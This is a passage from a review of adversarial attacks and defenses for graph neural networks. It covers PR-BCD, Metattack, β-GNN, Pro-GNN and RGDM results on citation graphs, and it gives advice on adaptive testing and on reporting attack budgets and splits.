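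Gosch and colleagues used PR-BCD for both training and testing. They first explained that earlier results on adversarial training were hard to interpret because the experiments had the memorization problem of the usual citation-graph setup and because most of the gain came from self-training. In self-training, a first model labels the unlabeled nodes of the clean graph, and a second model learns from those labels. With this information leaked from the clean graph, an adversarially trained GPRGNN kept almost constant accuracy under severe attacks.

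The team then kept validation and test nodes out of the training graph, and adversarial training still helped. On Citeseer, under PR-BCD at a 25% budget, accuracy was 38.0% for the GCN, 52.6% for Soft-Median-GDC and 64.3% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN. Training on the same attack as the test explains little of this, because a GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD still reached 60.9% under PR-BCD, although the two attacks are closely related. These results are good evidence that adversarial training helps against edge changes in evasion attacks.

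LR-BCD is PR-BCD with an added limit. In most of these experiments, the attacker may change at most half as many links at any node as the node has. PR-BCD can use every perturbation available to LR-BCD, so it should do at least as much damage, but on GAT it did less. In the Citeseer experiments, at the same 25% budget, LR-BCD lowered an undefended GAT's accuracy to 29.4% and PR-BCD only to 35.7%. Lee and Park later got nearly the same pair of numbers on Cora, 29.5% and 36.2%. Both studies averaged over few runs, but the agreement suggests that PR-BCD regularly misses better perturbations on an undefended GAT. It could miss more on a defended model, so a single PR-BCD run on a paper's own defense is not enough to establish that defense's robustness.

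### β-GNN and the fixed-rate test

Aslan and colleagues write the goal of β-GNN as a worst-case problem: training should minimize the loss under the most harmful perturbation within the budget. Their experiments contain no search for that perturbation, since neither Metattack nor Nettack takes β-GNN into account. These are the Metattack results on Cora:

| Model | Clean | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
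| Feature-only network | 62.3 | 63.5 | 63.3 |
| Undefended GCN | 83.6 | 74.8 | 58.7 |
| GCN inside β-GNN | 83.2 | 76.7 | 68.6 |
| GPRGNN | 83.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| GPRGNN inside β-GNN | 83.5 | 79.1 | 74.8 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 80.7 | – | 74.1 |
| Pro-GNN | 84.7 | – | 57.1 |

In the comparison with other defenses, β-GNN contains GPRGNN and beats the GCN by 16 points at the 20% rate. About ten of those points come from replacing the GCN with GPRGNN, and under six come from the paper's proposed mixing. On Pubmed at the same rate, mixing raised GPRGNN's accuracy by only 0.1 points. On Cora, GCN-Jaccard is within a point of β-GNN, although it did no better than the GCN under the adaptive attacks of 2022.

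The table lists Pro-GNN's accuracy as 57.1%, but the 2020 paper reported 73.3% on Cora at the same Metattack rate. The GCN's accuracy is nearly the same in both papers (58.7% and 59.6%), so a much stronger attack probably doesn't explain the difference. Aslan and colleagues ran the competing defenses with the settings suggested in the DeepRobust paper, and poor settings may be the cause. The 16.2-point gap between the two Pro-GNN results is as large as β-GNN's lead over the GCN.

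An attacker who knew the design would have an obvious place to start. β-GNN has a single weight $\beta$ for the whole graph and learns it during training, from the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\beta}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat y}\,\big(\hat y_{\text{GNN}}-\hat y_{\text{features}}\big).$$

The weight $\beta$ falls when the GNN does worse than the feature-only network on the nodes that determine the loss. An attacker could leave the neighborhoods of the labeled nodes alone, so that the GNN still performs well there, and use the attack budget around the test nodes. This might fail in practice, since the validation nodes could reveal the attack, but Metattack as published is not designed to try it. In one of the paper's own results, with GAT as the GNN and Nettack on Pubmed, $\beta$ did not clearly separate clean graphs from attacked ones.

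### Why the old test persists

Fixed, pre-attacked graphs appeal to researchers partly because new results can be added to existing tables. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues listed accuracies for the undefended GCN and Pro-GNN on Cora that match the 2020 Pro-GNN table at 0, 15 and 25% Metattack. These tables can still show a large gain for a defense that does no better than a network using only node features. Adding RGDM's artificial nodes raised the GCN's accuracy by 13.9 points to 61.4% at the highest attack rate, just below the feature-only network in the 2020 paper.

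Wang and colleagues focus on the gain from adding RGDM to SG-GSR, a much stronger defense, where the improvement is modest, from 77.8% to 79.1%. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the generator and of SG-GSR, with the same number of edge changes. In the harsher of two versions of this attack, SG-GSR fell to 74.5% and the combination with RGDM to 76.9%. The lead grew from 1.3 points to 2.4, so an adaptive test doesn't always shrink a reported gain. But both versions of the attack build on Metattack, which is greedy, and Wang and colleagues rightly add that the results don't establish immunity to other adaptive attacks.

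Poisoning attacks on such systems also take a lot of computing time. Training RGDM's autoencoder on Pubmed takes 153 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Retraining it after each of the roughly 11,000 edge changes in a 25% Metattack would take more than three years. Wang and colleagues instead have the attacker change the finished, augmented graph. Older defenses can pose the same problem. Aslan and colleagues needed almost two days to train Pro-GNN once on a graph of 5,201 web pages. Evasion attacks need no retraining, which is probably why adaptive testing has spread more easily for them.

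Lee and Park attacked their own graph-repairing network directly. On Cora, under PR-BCD at a 50% budget, a GCN protected by it kept 61.3% accuracy, against 29.3% for a GCN alone and 48.2% for Soft-Median-GDC. But they compared it with GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and the newer GOOD-AT using only perturbations transferred from a GCN. They argued that these three methods delete edges or cut rank in ways that block gradient attacks, and that each would need a different attack strategy. On Citeseer at the 50% budget, their method scored 66.4% in this transfer test, GOOD-AT 56.6% and GCN-SVD 46.7%.

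That reason is only partly convincing, because the 2022 team had already published ways around the obstacles in GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD. The transferred test probably favored the older methods, so Lee and Park's lead over them may be larger than it looks. Their own network should also be tested harder. It repairs the graph in up to five rounds, and on randomly perturbed graphs they measured that each round shrank the difference between two inputs to less than half. If the differences caused by hostile edges shrink in the same way, the network is really robust, but the attacker's gradient shrinks too. A gradient-free search, like the 2025 evolutionary attack, would help separate the two effects.

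A defense can be open to adaptive attack even when researchers don't see how to attack it. RUNG's designers left the elastic model out of their adaptive comparison because they were unsure how to attack it, and used the 2022 collection of perturbed graphs instead. By 2026, Ngo and colleagues were running an adaptive version of PR-BCD on that model.

### Reporting advice and the faults it would catch

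The 2022 study and the better papers since then recommend, or at least follow, much the same practices. Each one catches a different fault.

Naming the surrogate takes the least effort. *Personalized Layer Selection for Graph Neural Networks* does it in one sentence, describing its attack as the black-box version of Metattack with a GCN as surrogate, so readers know that the result comes from a transfer test. The same detail would have clarified the many papers that wrote only "PGD" and left readers to guess the target. But naming the surrogate doesn't make the test harder, so GCN-SVD would still have kept its good scores.

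Attacking the final model would have revealed GCN-SVD's weakness, and in the RUNG experiments such attacks removed most of GNNGuard's 20-point lead. Gosch and colleagues call adaptive attacks the "gold standard" for measuring robustness. The GAT results show why a paper should also test the same model with transferred and more restricted attacks and report the lowest accuracy.

Both the baseline and the competing defenses need to be tuned. An untuned GCN makes any defense look better, and Pro-GNN's 16-point shortfall in the β-GNN comparison may also be due to poor tuning. A simple check is to compare a competitor's score with the one in its own paper and explain any large difference.

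Several splits, each with its own perturbation, show whether a small lead would survive on another graph. RUNG's designers used five and Gosch and colleagues three. Wang and colleagues add a useful refinement, which is to run a model with and without the defense on the same perturbed graph and average the differences. For two accuracies $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b),$$

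and if both models find the same graphs hard, the last term removes most of the noise. SG-GSR's accuracy on attacked Cora varied by 1.3 points between runs, as much as the gain from RGDM, but the paired gain varied by only 0.3. The many leads of a few tenths of a point on the released Cora graphs never faced a test like this.

Reporting results across the whole range of attack budgets prevents a paper from relying on one convenient budget. On Cora, RUNG and Soft-Median are 0.2 points apart at a 10% budget and 7 points apart at 40%, so either figure alone would mislead. The results should also include the feature-only network, which would have shown that several defenses in the 2020 table did worse than a model that ignores the links.

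Attack budgets given as percentages are also hard to compare unless each paper says what the percentage is of. Gosch and colleagues count 5% of Cora-ML's edges as 798 changes, while the Metattack paper allowed 399 at the same rate, apparently because one count includes each link in both directions. In Gosch and colleagues' own experiments, the budget is a share of the links at the test nodes. Since a tenth of the nodes are test nodes, a 25% budget comes to roughly 2.5% of all links, concentrated in a small part of the graph. Readers can therefore compare this 25% with RUNG's 40% only if both papers give the number of changed edges.
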